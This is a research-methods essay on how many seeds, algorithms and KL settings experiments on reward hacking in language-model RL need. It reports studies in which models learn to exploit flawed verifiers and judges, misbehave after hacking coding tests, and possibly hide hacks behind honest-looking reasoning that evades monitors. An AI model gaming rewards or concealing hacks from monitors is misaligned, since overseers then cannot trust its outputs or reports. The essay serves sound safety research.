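*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a more consistent result from a GRPO experiment, in which all five seeds moved towards hacking. On average, the share of test answers that the flawed verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Hacks already made up 56% of the model's answers at the start, so no run had to discover the loophole. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the untrained model almost never hacks, so when a run first finds the hack and whether the hack gets reinforced depend much more on chance.

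Some of the variation that looks random has a measurable cause. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using judge models that sometimes accept nonsense answers such as a lone bracket. They defined the exposure of each type of nonsense as how often the starting model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge, and the first exploit to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure.

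One of their judges was exploitable in only one of three seeds on hard problems. The seeds also determined how often each exploit appeared in the model's earlier fine-tuning data. In the main runs, no exploit took hold below a certain level of exposure, and only that one seed had an exploit above that level. A group that measures how often its starting model already hacks can therefore explain some differences between seeds that would otherwise look random.

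### Seed counts for continuous outcomes

Hack rates can also be similar across seeds instead of splitting between two extremes. In the biography environment, Wong and colleagues scored detail and factual correctness on scales from 0 to 1. Without a countermeasure, the averages over ten seeds were 0.96 for detail and 0.11 for correctness, each with a standard error of 0.01. That implies a standard deviation between seeds of only about 0.03, so every run must have learned a similar habit of inventing facts.

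For outcomes like these, the number of seeds per arm follows from a standard power calculation:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Δ is the difference the experiment should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, works through an example with a σ of 0.05 (5 percentage points), about what he measured in his own experiments. The number of seeds needed quadruples when the effect halves. Detecting a 5-point effect takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point effect takes 44 and a 2-point effect takes about 99.

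The number of seeds needed depends just as strongly on σ, which varies a lot between experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results from three seeds of reinforcement learning on coding problems. The standard deviation in accuracy was about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one. With a σ of 1 point, four seeds per arm are enough to detect a 2-point effect. But even for the 32-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation reached 3.3 points on a measure of how the programs failed. A group that estimates σ from accuracy results could badly underestimate how many seeds it needs to study behaviour.

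Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar gap in speech recognition. They fine-tuned one speech model with six seeds. On recordings similar to the training data, the six models' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On a more varied public collection, the error rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that scored best on the first set scored worst on this one. They also tested every combination of three seeds and three levels of audio compression. On their main measure of unequal performance between ethnic groups, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation and compression for 8%. Compression mattered more for gender and age.

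The σ in the formula has to come from separate training runs. Evaluation noise is a different quantity and can be large. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine trained models with 20 evaluation seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. One of those benchmarks has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds over 3 points. Larger test sets reduce only evaluation noise. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the evaluation uncertainty shrank by a factor of nine, but the standard deviation between training seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

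Reducing σ, the spread in results between seeds, can take less compute than adding seeds. Verma found that results varied about a third as much between seeds with weights compressed to 4 bits as with 16-bit weights, which cut the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. But compressing the weights might also change how readily a model learns to hack, so the more precise result would apply to a slightly different experiment.

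### Why a few seeds can look too consistent

To use the formula, a researcher needs an estimate of σ, and a handful of runs gives a poor one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. They used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples, so the runs lacked the randomness that reinforcement learning adds. Two runs scored 76.2 and 76.4, and the other scored 68.7. The estimate of σ is 4.4 points from all three runs, but would have been about 0.1 from the two close scores alone.

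The gap between the best and worst seed was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe. By the time they found this, they had built five more training datasets to fix what they thought was a data problem. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These figures assume a 90% chance of detecting the effect, a stricter standard than Verma's. They did not have the budget for either number of seeds.

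Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in robotics. *CRAX* introduces a fast benchmark in which simulated robots learn tasks while obeying safety limits. Because the simulations need little compute, the researchers could train eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and measure how the 95% confidence interval shrank as they added seeds. Averaged across tasks, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, then shrank slowly. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% on the easiest tasks but 30% on the hardest, where a robot occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

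On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more. A researcher who had run only three seeds could not have detected this from the results.

An experiment with only a few seeds can easily miss a failure that occurs in a minority of runs. If one run in five goes wrong, an experiment with three seeds will miss the problem 51% of the time, one with ten seeds 11% and one with 20 seeds 1%. A study that sees no failures in three runs per arm may therefore report small error bars for a countermeasure that fails a fifth of the time.

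Even six seeds give only a rough estimate of σ. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The required number of seeds is proportional to σ², so it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 times the calculated value. Ginjala and colleagues accordingly describe their own seed requirements as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also found that the requirement more than halved when they trained on about twice as much data, so a σ measured in one setup may not apply to another.

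### When one seed is enough

Verma argues that a single seed is enough in some cases. His example measures how many tokens a language model accepts on average in speculative decoding, a method that speeds up the model by letting a faster component guess several tokens ahead. The number varied little between prompts, and changing the sampling temperature moved the result by only 1.6 percentage points. He used this to estimate the uncertainty at about 2 points either way, without running a second seed.

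The argument works because a single trial covers the main source of variation by using many prompts. It also works for repeated measurements of a program's speed. It fails for a countermeasure because the variation that matters is between training runs. Verma rules out using a single seed to show small gains from reinforcement learning or to support any claim that a method is stable across runs.

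### Sharing seeds between arms

Researchers often use the same seeds in every arm, so that each run with the countermeasure can be paired with a run in another arm that used the training data in the same order. Every arm still has to train with every seed, but pairing can make the comparison more precise. It does so only if a seed that leads to more hacking in one arm also tends to do so in the other. If the outcomes of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the number of seeds needed per arm for a continuous outcome falls from n to n(1 − ρ). For example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the requirement from 16 seeds to 8.

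There are reasons to expect a modest correlation at best between runs that share a seed but differ in their penalty. Once the penalty changes one model, the two models produce different responses and learn from different rewards, even if they see the problems in the same order. Software adds more randomness. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces an experiment on preventing reward hacking in a small simulated world, warns that results can differ between runs even with the same seed, because the training libraries aren't fully deterministic. However, Wong and colleagues' probe, trained on hacks from three seeds, was more reliable on reruns of those seeds than on new ones, so data order does seem to have a lasting effect on the model. Anyone who builds a monitor from certain seeds should therefore test it on others.

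Pairing can make an all-or-nothing result look weaker. The usual paired test, McNemar's, ignores pairs in which both runs ended the same way. Lyu and colleagues used it to compare hard and easy problems in 12 pairs of runs. The model exploited the judge only on the hard problems in seven pairs and only on the easy ones in none, which gives p = 0.016. The smallest possible p-value with d differing pairs is 2/2^d, so reaching p < 0.05 takes at least six differing pairs. If a behaviour appears in all five runs of one arm and none of the five in the other, McNemar's test gives p = 0.06, while Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives p = 0.008.

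Sharing starting models saves some compute but makes the runs less independent. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned three starting models and used them for 33 of their main runs, so an oddity in one starting model could affect eleven results. They therefore also counted results by starting model, with six more models from follow-up experiments bringing the total to nine. Using exposure to predict the exploit was right every time for all nine, while using the judge's error rate alone was right every time for only two.

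Sharing the control arm saves more compute. A group testing eight countermeasures needs only one set of runs without any countermeasure, so it can make that set large. If hacking appears in all ten control runs and in none of three runs with a countermeasure, Fisher's test gives p = 0.0035, compared with 0.10 for three control runs. The upper bound on the countermeasure's failure rate is still 63%, because only more runs with the countermeasure can lower it.

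## How much results change with the algorithm and the KL coefficient

Changing the training algorithm can affect an experiment on reward hacking in two ways. It can change how much models hack in every arm, which statisticians call a main effect. It can also change how much a countermeasure helps, which is an interaction. If h is the hack rate, the interaction between a countermeasure and the choice of GRPO or RLOO is

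$$I = \big(h_{\text{GRPO, without}} - h_{\text{GRPO, with}}\big) - \big(h_{\text{RLOO, without}} - h_{\text{RLOO, with}}\big)$$

Most published evidence on algorithms and KL coefficients is about main effects, which researchers can estimate without testing a countermeasure. But the argument for replicating countermeasure results depends mostly on interactions, meaning how much a countermeasure's effect changes with the algorithm or KL coefficient.

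A large main effect makes some kind of interaction likely. Suppose a countermeasure cuts hacking from 80% to 40% under RLOO and from 40% to 20% under GRPO. The claim that it prevents half of all hacks is true under both algorithms. But it removes 40 percentage points under RLOO and only 20 under GRPO, and the claim that it keeps hacking below 25% is true only under GRPO.

### Hack rates under GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

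*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compares three algorithms on the two-, four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text. The deliberately exploitable reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, whether or not the question was dangerous. Long responses lost points. After training on 500 prompts, each model answered 500 test questions, and a much larger model judged which answers were hacks, such as needless or canned refusals.

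Under GRPO, 48–53% of answers were hacks, depending on model size, compared with 67–68% under RLOO. DAPO's rate was similar to RLOO's at two billion parameters (67.2%), but fell to 48.5% at four billion and 45.5% at eight billion.

The gaps of 14 to 20 points between GRPO and RLOO are much larger than the sampling error from 500 answers, which is about 2 points per model. The researchers don't give a number of seeds, so how much the results vary between training runs is unknown. RLOO was worse than GRPO at all three sizes, but if the two were equally prone to hacking, one of them would still be worse at all three sizes a quarter of the time by chance. DAPO's lead over GRPO at eight billion parameters is only a few points, which is too small to mean much without more seeds.

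The researchers attribute the ranking to how each algorithm handles an extreme reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks the signal from such a reward, and RLOO does not. If one of eight sampled responses is the 5-point refusal and the others earn −1, the refusal's advantage is 6 under RLOO and about 2.6 under GRPO. The researchers also suggest that DAPO's separate upper and lower clipping limits help larger models keep their responses varied.

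They did not test this explanation. The simplest test would be to run GRPO without the division, or RLOO with it, and see whether the hack rates swapped. The explanation of DAPO's results is also doubtful because the researchers list a single clipping limit of 0.2 for DAPO, so that arm may not have used separate limits at all. They list the KL penalty as part of the reward only for the RLOO arm, so that arm may have differed from the others in more than the advantage calculation.

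The reward makes the results harder to interpret, because models learned almost nothing from it except to give the refusal sentence. An algorithm that learned slowly would therefore look resistant to hacking. At two billion parameters, GRPO gained reward most slowly and RLOO fastest, though all three algorithms had the same learning rate and number of epochs. With more training, GRPO might have reached RLOO's hack rate. The rates near 67% may also be a ceiling, because a model that refuses everything hacks only on the questions it should have answered. That would explain why RLOO had almost the same rate at every size.

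### Algorithm or learning rate

*Wrong the Same Way* provides better evidence, though from a far smaller model, a network of about 100,000 parameters trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Because only 100 answers are possible, the researchers could calculate the probability of each one exactly, and all the remaining variation came from the seeds. They ran ten seeds per condition.

The verifier accepted the correct answer to each problem and also one wrong answer. That wrong answer was different for every problem in one condition and the same for all 64 problems in another. The conditions differed only in how many problems shared a wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. The table shows how much training changed that share, in percentage points.

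| Training method | Learning rate | Different wrong answer on each problem | Same wrong answer on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy gradient with Adam | 0.0003 | −10 | −5 |
| | 0.001 | −10 | +3 |
| | 0.003 | −10 | +60 |
| | 0.01 | +21 | +87 |
| | 0.03 | +33 | +65 (training diverged) |
| GRPO with sampled answers | 0.0003 | −10 | −3 |
| | 0.001 | −10 | +62 |
| | 0.003 | −8 | +87 |
| Exact policy gradient with SGD | 0.3 | −8 | +87 |
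| | 1 | +15 | +77 |
| | 3 | +27 | +30 (training diverged) |

In every row, hacking ended higher when the problems shared a wrong answer. It also clearly increased with sharing across intermediate levels at every setting except the highest SGD learning rate, where training diverged. This happens because all the problems use the same weights. Training on one problem makes the wrong answer more likely on all of them if it is accepted there, and less likely if it is rejected. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the trend disappeared.

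Whether training increased or reduced hacking depended on the learning rate. For wrong answers that passed on only one problem, training reduced hacking in all ten seeds at the three lowest Adam learning rates and increased it in all ten at the two highest. A group that ran ten seeds at a learning rate of 0.003 would be very confident that training removes such hacks, while a group that used 0.01 would be equally confident of the opposite. Neither group would have discovered the disagreement by running more seeds at the same learning rate.

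The reward alone might not reveal the problem either. When all the problems shared a wrong answer, the verifier accepted essentially every answer at learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, but the change in hacking ranged from 3 to 87 points. At 0.001, the final share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% across seeds. At 0.003 and above, all ten seeds moved towards hacking. The number of seeds an experiment needs can therefore depend on the setting.

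The table also suggests why comparisons between algorithms are hard to interpret. At a learning rate of 0.001, switching from the exact policy gradient to GRPO raised the change from +3 to +62 points. Keeping the exact policy gradient and tripling the learning rate raised it to +60. A researcher who compared the two algorithms only at 0.001 would report that GRPO produces far more hacking, when a modest increase in learning rate has about the same effect. The comparison of GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on Qwen3-VL used one learning rate for all three, so it can't show whether differences in their results come from the algorithm or the learning rate.

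This version of GRPO had no clipping or KL penalty, and the answers were only two digits long. The researchers also taught the starting model the wrong answers before reinforcement learning, so the model didn't have to discover them during any run. The exact learning rates don't apply to language models, but the experiment shows that a result can reverse direction within the range of settings a researcher might try.

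### What a KL penalty changes

For the objective in the first section, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

At the optimum, the KL penalty preserves the relative odds of two responses with the same reward, because their probabilities in the starting model are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose the starting model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time, and both earn full reward. Hacks will then make up 0.5% of rewarded responses, whatever the value of β.

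In the multiplication experiment, the KL penalty did harm. Without it, training removed most of the wrong answers that passed on only one problem. As the researchers raised the KL coefficient β to 0.3, this benefit gradually disappeared, and accuracy, again measured over ten seeds, fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The KL penalty is more useful when training without it would make the model much worse. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using a small language model as the judge. The models learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. Without a penalty, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%, while with a tuned penalty it rose to 55.5%. When a rule checked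 the answers instead, the KL penalty reduced the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2%.

Larger models also provide some evidence on β. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned in training to hack their coding tests also misbehaved in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this using open models and DAPO. In one part of the study, the prompt described three ways to cheat the tests and told the model not to use them. The researchers trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

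All four models learned to hack at most values of β. In a wider set of runs on a 32-billion-parameter model, hacking appeared sooner when β was lower. But even β = 0.02 only weakly deters hacking when passing the tests earns 4 points.

The penalty may have affected the models' reasoning more than their hack rates. At β = 0.02, the models more often wrote out an attempt at an honest solution and then submitted a hack, while at β = 0 their reasoning more often mentioned the hack. Golechha and colleagues saw this in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but say they ran too few seeds to claim that the penalty caused it.

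They also found more emergent misalignment without the penalty, though not in every case. The 7-billion-parameter model's average misalignment score was 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In another part of the study, the same model learned about the hacks from synthetic documents, and two seeds scored 12.8% and 10.0% at β = 0. The two seeds differed by 26 points on the test that contributed most to those scores. A difference of a few points between values of β is therefore not worth explaining without many more runs.

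### Why the same β can mean different penalties

A program can't calculate the KL divergence exactly, because that would require the probability of every possible response. It estimates the divergence from the responses the model actually writes. If u is the probability of a token under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training, the two common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

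The estimators K1 and K3 both give the right KL divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less. The program can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. Shah and colleagues worked out the gradient for all four combinations and found that it is correct on average only when K1 is subtracted from the reward.

K1 in the loss is equivalent to having no penalty. It makes each sampled token slightly less likely, but the model samples likely tokens more often, and the effects cancel out on average. Even with β set to 1, it adds only noise. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, does restrain the model, but it approximates a different quantity, the forward KL divergence. That divergence mainly penalizes the model for abandoning responses it used to give, and is less sensitive to new ones becoming common.

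A simplified example shows how much this could matter for hacking. Suppose the model starts with a probability q of hacking a problem and otherwise always fails it. The hack earns R points more than failing, and training continues until the reward and the penalty balance. With K1 in the reward, the final probability of hacking, p, satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{R}{\beta}$$

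With K3 in the loss, it satisfies

$$R\,p\,(1-p) = \beta\,(p - q)$$

The table gives the result for a hack that starts at 0.1% and earns 3 extra points.

| β | K1 in the reward | K3 in the loss | K1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| 1 | 2% | 67% | 100% |

At β = 1, the hack rate ends at 2%, 67% or 100%, depending on the version of the KL penalty, which many papers don't report. No conversion factor would make β comparable across versions, because K3 in the loss constrains the model slightly more at low values of β and much less at high ones. At β = 0.04, the choice of version hardly affects the final rate, since none of them stops the hack. It could still affect how quickly the hack spreads, and so the result of a run that stops early.

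The example assumes that the algorithm, unlike GRPO, doesn't rescale the reward, and that nothing else limits training. Real runs also depend on the choice of KL estimator. To isolate its effect, Shah and colleagues used RLOO throughout and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at four values of β. With the K3 estimator in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every value. With K1 in the loss, it became unstable at some values for Qwen and at all but one for Llama.

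K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. None of these experiments measured reward hacking.

Moving an experiment to another codebase can therefore change the KL penalty even if β stays the same. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put the K1 estimator in the reward in three popular libraries (veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL), and each library names these settings differently. A fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have dropped the KL penalty from its loss. A paper that reports β should also report the estimator, whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss, and whether the algorithm rescales the reward.

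β may not even stay constant during a run. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZERO*, used AI agents to adjust GRPO's hyperparameters between stages of training. In the best strategies they found on four tasks, regularization settings such as β mostly moved up and down. On a chemistry task, the KL term jumped sixteenfold without any improvement in the model's scores, and the system responded by raising the penalty fivefold. They measured task performance, so whether such schedules affect hacking is an open question. But a grid of three fixed coefficients would not cover them.

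### Gradient regularization compared with a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. They argue that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the model makes a large difference to its score. Real improvements should be less sensitive to such changes. Penalizing large gradients steers training towards flatter regions while still letting the model move far from where it started.

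Their method calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly in that direction, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients to estimate the penalty. This adds little to the length of a run. In one of their experiments, each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The method did better than a KL penalty in every comparison in the table, which shows accuracy on school mathematics.

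| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The results for the smaller model are averages over three seeds. With a judge, the 17-point gap between the two penalties is many times larger than the standard deviations across those seeds, which were 1.7 and 2.8 points. The larger model's results have no measure of variation. The ranking was the same when the reward came from a reward model trained on preferences between responses. In that setting, a three-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization and 52.8% of the time with a KL penalty.

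In those preference experiments, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty at each model size, so the choice of β was fair to the KL penalty. However, they put the KL penalty in the loss, and Shah and colleagues got better results with it in the reward. Nobody seems to have compared the reward version with gradient regularization, so some of gradient regularization's advantage could come from being tested against a weaker form of the KL penalty.

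All of these reinforcement learning runs also used one algorithm, Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division changes the size of the gradient, which the new penalty acts on. When nearly all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, standard GRPO scales up the small differences between them, and the penalty might then hold back useful learning. Gradient regularization is therefore worth testing under a second algorithm.

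### Whether countermeasures work under other settings

Very few experiments have compared results with and without a countermeasure under more than one algorithm. One exception is ODIN, a 2024 method for stopping models from earning higher rewards by writing longer answers. It trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning. Its developers tested it with PPO and ReMax, which replaces PPO's value function with the reward for the model's most likely response. ODIN improved the trade-off between quality and length under both. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the algorithm, but it covers only one kind of reward hack and two algorithms.

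Ackermann and colleagues ran another such test while studying a different countermeasure, reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. They argue that these resets also lead training to flatter regions. They tried the resets on a summarization task under GRPO and under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model. The table shows how often each model's summaries beat the reference summaries, according to a stronger reward model that served as the ground truth.

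| Model | GRPO | GRPO with resets | DPO | DPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets added an average of 10 points under GRPO and almost nothing under DPO. This difference was absent for one of the four models, and a paired test across all four gives p ≈ 0.11. The researchers suggest that resets don't help DPO because it has no reward model to exploit. If so, someone could have predicted that this countermeasure would depend on the algorithm. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of switching between GRPO and RLOO, which both maximize a reward.

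The multiplication experiment varied a different setting, the learning rate. The initial verifier wrongly accepted one shared answer on all 64 problems and a separate wrong answer on each problem. The researchers compared two patches that each removed 64 errors, either the shared answer or all the separate ones. At a learning rate of 0.001, removing the shared answer left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the separate ones. At 0.003, the difference was 38 points, with a standard error of 9. The same patch was better at both learning rates, but its advantage was almost five times as large at the higher one. The verifier's reward was at least 97% in every case, so it would not have revealed these differences in accuracy.

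*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compared algorithms and tested a countermeasure, but did not test whether the countermeasure's effect depends on the algorithm. The countermeasure was an improved reward that compared the model's response with a reference answer. It cut the hack rate from 42.6% to 25.5% at two billion parameters and from 19.1% to 14.5% at eight billion. But the researchers tested it only under GRPO, and compared the algorithms only under the extreme refusal reward. Training the smallest model with both the original and the improved reward under RLOO and DAPO would have taken four more runs per seed.

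Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompting at only one KL coefficient, β = 0.02. They compared six prompts on the 7-billion-parameter model, which ranged from forbidding hacking to requesting it. Anthropic had found that permissive prompts reduced emergent misalignment. In this experiment, the prompts that permitted hacking produced the most misalignment on two of the tests, although the results were noisy. The researchers later expected more misalignment without a KL penalty, so the prompts might have compared differently at β = 0.

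Monitors that read a model's reasoning could be especially sensitive to the KL coefficient, β. If a KL penalty makes models hide their hacks behind honest-looking reasoning, such a monitor would catch fewer hacks as β rises, even if the hack rate stayed the same. No published experiment appears to compare training with and without a penalty on detected hacks under several algorithms or values of β.

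## How much evidence an extra run adds

A group with enough compute for 20 more runs could train ten more pairs of models, one with the countermeasure and one without, under the algorithm it already uses, or it could tune a second algorithm and train five pairs under that one. A simple model of where the variation comes from shows which option provides more evidence.

### A model of the measured effect

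Take the difference in hack rate between two models, one trained with the countermeasure and one without, under the same algorithm. For pair i under algorithm j, this difference is

$$d_{ij} = \mu + A_j + e_{ij}$$

μ is the countermeasure's average effect across algorithms, A_j is how far its effect under algorithm j departs from that average, and e_ij is seed noise. σ_A is the standard deviation of the departures, and σ_s is the standard deviation of the seed noise. With a algorithms and n pairs under each, the average measured effect has the variance

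$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{a} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{a\,n}$$

More seeds shrink only the second term, while more algorithms shrink both.

Suppose σ_s is 0.4 and σ_A is 0.2, where 1 stands for 100 percentage points. (With all-or-nothing outcomes, σ_s is 0.4 if every unprotected run hacks and one in five protected runs does.) The standard error of the estimated average effect is then 27 points with five pairs under GRPO, 24 with ten and just over 20 with a hundred. No number of pairs under GRPO alone can bring it below 20, but ten pairs split evenly between two algorithms bring it down to 19. If the claim is only about GRPO, the σ_A term drops out, and ten pairs under GRPO give a standard error of 13 points.

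Statisticians use the same model for trials that take place at several hospitals or schools. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2000) shows how the chance of detecting an effect depends on the number of sites. Here, sites correspond to algorithms and participants to runs. By the paper's formulas, a trial with 20 participants at each of 80 sites has about a 90% chance of detecting a small average effect that varies moderately between sites. If the same 1,600 participants are split evenly across four sites, the chance is 14%.

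Adding seeds has a similar limit in reinforcement learning. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared small agents with and without memory on 64 test maps of a grid world. Estimating the gap between them to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim is about those 64 maps, but 178 if it is about new maps. For the success rate of the agent without memory, the choice of maps alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 7 points either way, so no number of seeds could bring it within 5 points.

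Some apparent seed noise comes from the evaluation, which takes much less compute to repeat than training. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents with new random numbers, 8 of the 30 agents with memory changed between passing and failing a yes-or-no test of whether they had learned the task. Detecting a 10-point difference in how often agents pass that test takes 93 seeds with one evaluation per agent and 46 with three. Using the success rate instead takes only 11 seeds with one evaluation and 9 with three. A group that labels each run as hacked or honest should therefore repeat the evaluation to check that the labels are stable before it trains more runs.

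### How many seeds to run under each algorithm

Adding an algorithm costs more than adding a seed, because someone has to tune it. If each algorithm costs c_A to add and each pair of runs costs c_s, the total cost is a(c_A + n c_s). Multiplying the cost by the variance cancels a and leaves

$$\sigma_A^2 c_A + \sigma_s^2 c_s + n\,c_s\,\sigma_A^2 + \frac{c_A\,\sigma_s^2}{n}$$

Only the last two terms depend on n, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of pairs per algorithm is therefore

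$$n = \sqrt{\frac{c_A}{c_s}\cdot\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_A^2}}$$

Raudenbush and Liu derive an equivalent formula, but their n counts the participants in both arms, so it is twice as large. They note that the formula parallels a standard result for two-stage surveys, which first sample clusters, such as schools, and then people within each cluster.

If tuning an algorithm takes ten runs and a pair takes two, the compute ratio is 5. With σ_s at 0.4 and σ_A at 0.2, n is √20, or about 4.5. If the two variances are equal, n is √5, or about 2.2.

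The table shows how much evidence 60 runs provide, which cost about $2,500 in total for Qwen3-4B at the low GPU price. Every row includes ten tuning runs per algorithm, and σ_s is 0.4 throughout.

| Algorithms | Pairs per algorithm | Standard error if σ_A = 0 | If σ_A = 0.2 | If σ_A = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 points | 22 points | 41 points |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 17 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
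| 4 | 2 (56 runs in total) | 14 | 17 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 18 | 20 | 25 |

Going from one algorithm to two makes the largest difference whenever the effect varies between algorithms (σ_A > 0). If it doesn't vary, adding the second algorithm lowers precision by only one point. The exact number of pairs matters little. With σ_A at 0.2, using three to seven pairs takes at most about 5% more runs than the optimum to reach the same precision.

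A new KL coefficient usually needs no tuning, so c_A is close to zero, and under the formula the best design has as few pairs per coefficient as possible. A group that planned five pairs at one value of β could use the same compute to run one pair at each of five values, which would give a better estimate of the average effect across coefficients. But the group could detect only a strong trend with β, because seed noise would hide a weaker one.

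### Choosing a design when σ_A is unknown

Researchers can usually estimate σ_s roughly from their own runs, but almost nobody has measured σ_A for a countermeasure to reward hacking. Krishnamachari writes that interactions between a method and its operating conditions are usually the most important effects in systems research, so assuming σ_A is zero would be risky.

Two earlier results suggest its size. The effects of reference resets under GRPO and DPO differed by roughly 10 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points. In the multiplication experiment, the better verifier patch's advantage changed by 30 points between two learning rates, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. Each estimate comes from two settings and includes seed noise, and neither is based on a hack rate.

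A pilot study can't fix this if it covers only a few algorithms. Suppose five pairs under each of three algorithms show average effects of 80, 60 and 40 points. The variance of those averages is 400, but if σ_s is 40 points, seed noise alone would contribute 40²/5, or 320. That leaves 80 for the algorithms, so the estimate of σ_A is about 9 points. A test for any difference between the algorithms gives p = 0.32. The results would be consistent both with no variation between algorithms and with a σ_A far above 40 points.

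Not knowing σ_A also widens the confidence interval for the average effect. With three algorithms, five pairs each and a known σ_A of 0.2, the 95% interval extends 30 points either way. If the researchers estimate the variation from the same three algorithms, the interval extends about 67 points either way. With only two algorithms, it is wider than the whole range of possible effects. Testing two or three algorithms can show whether a countermeasure fails with any of them, but it can't support a precise claim about training algorithms in general.

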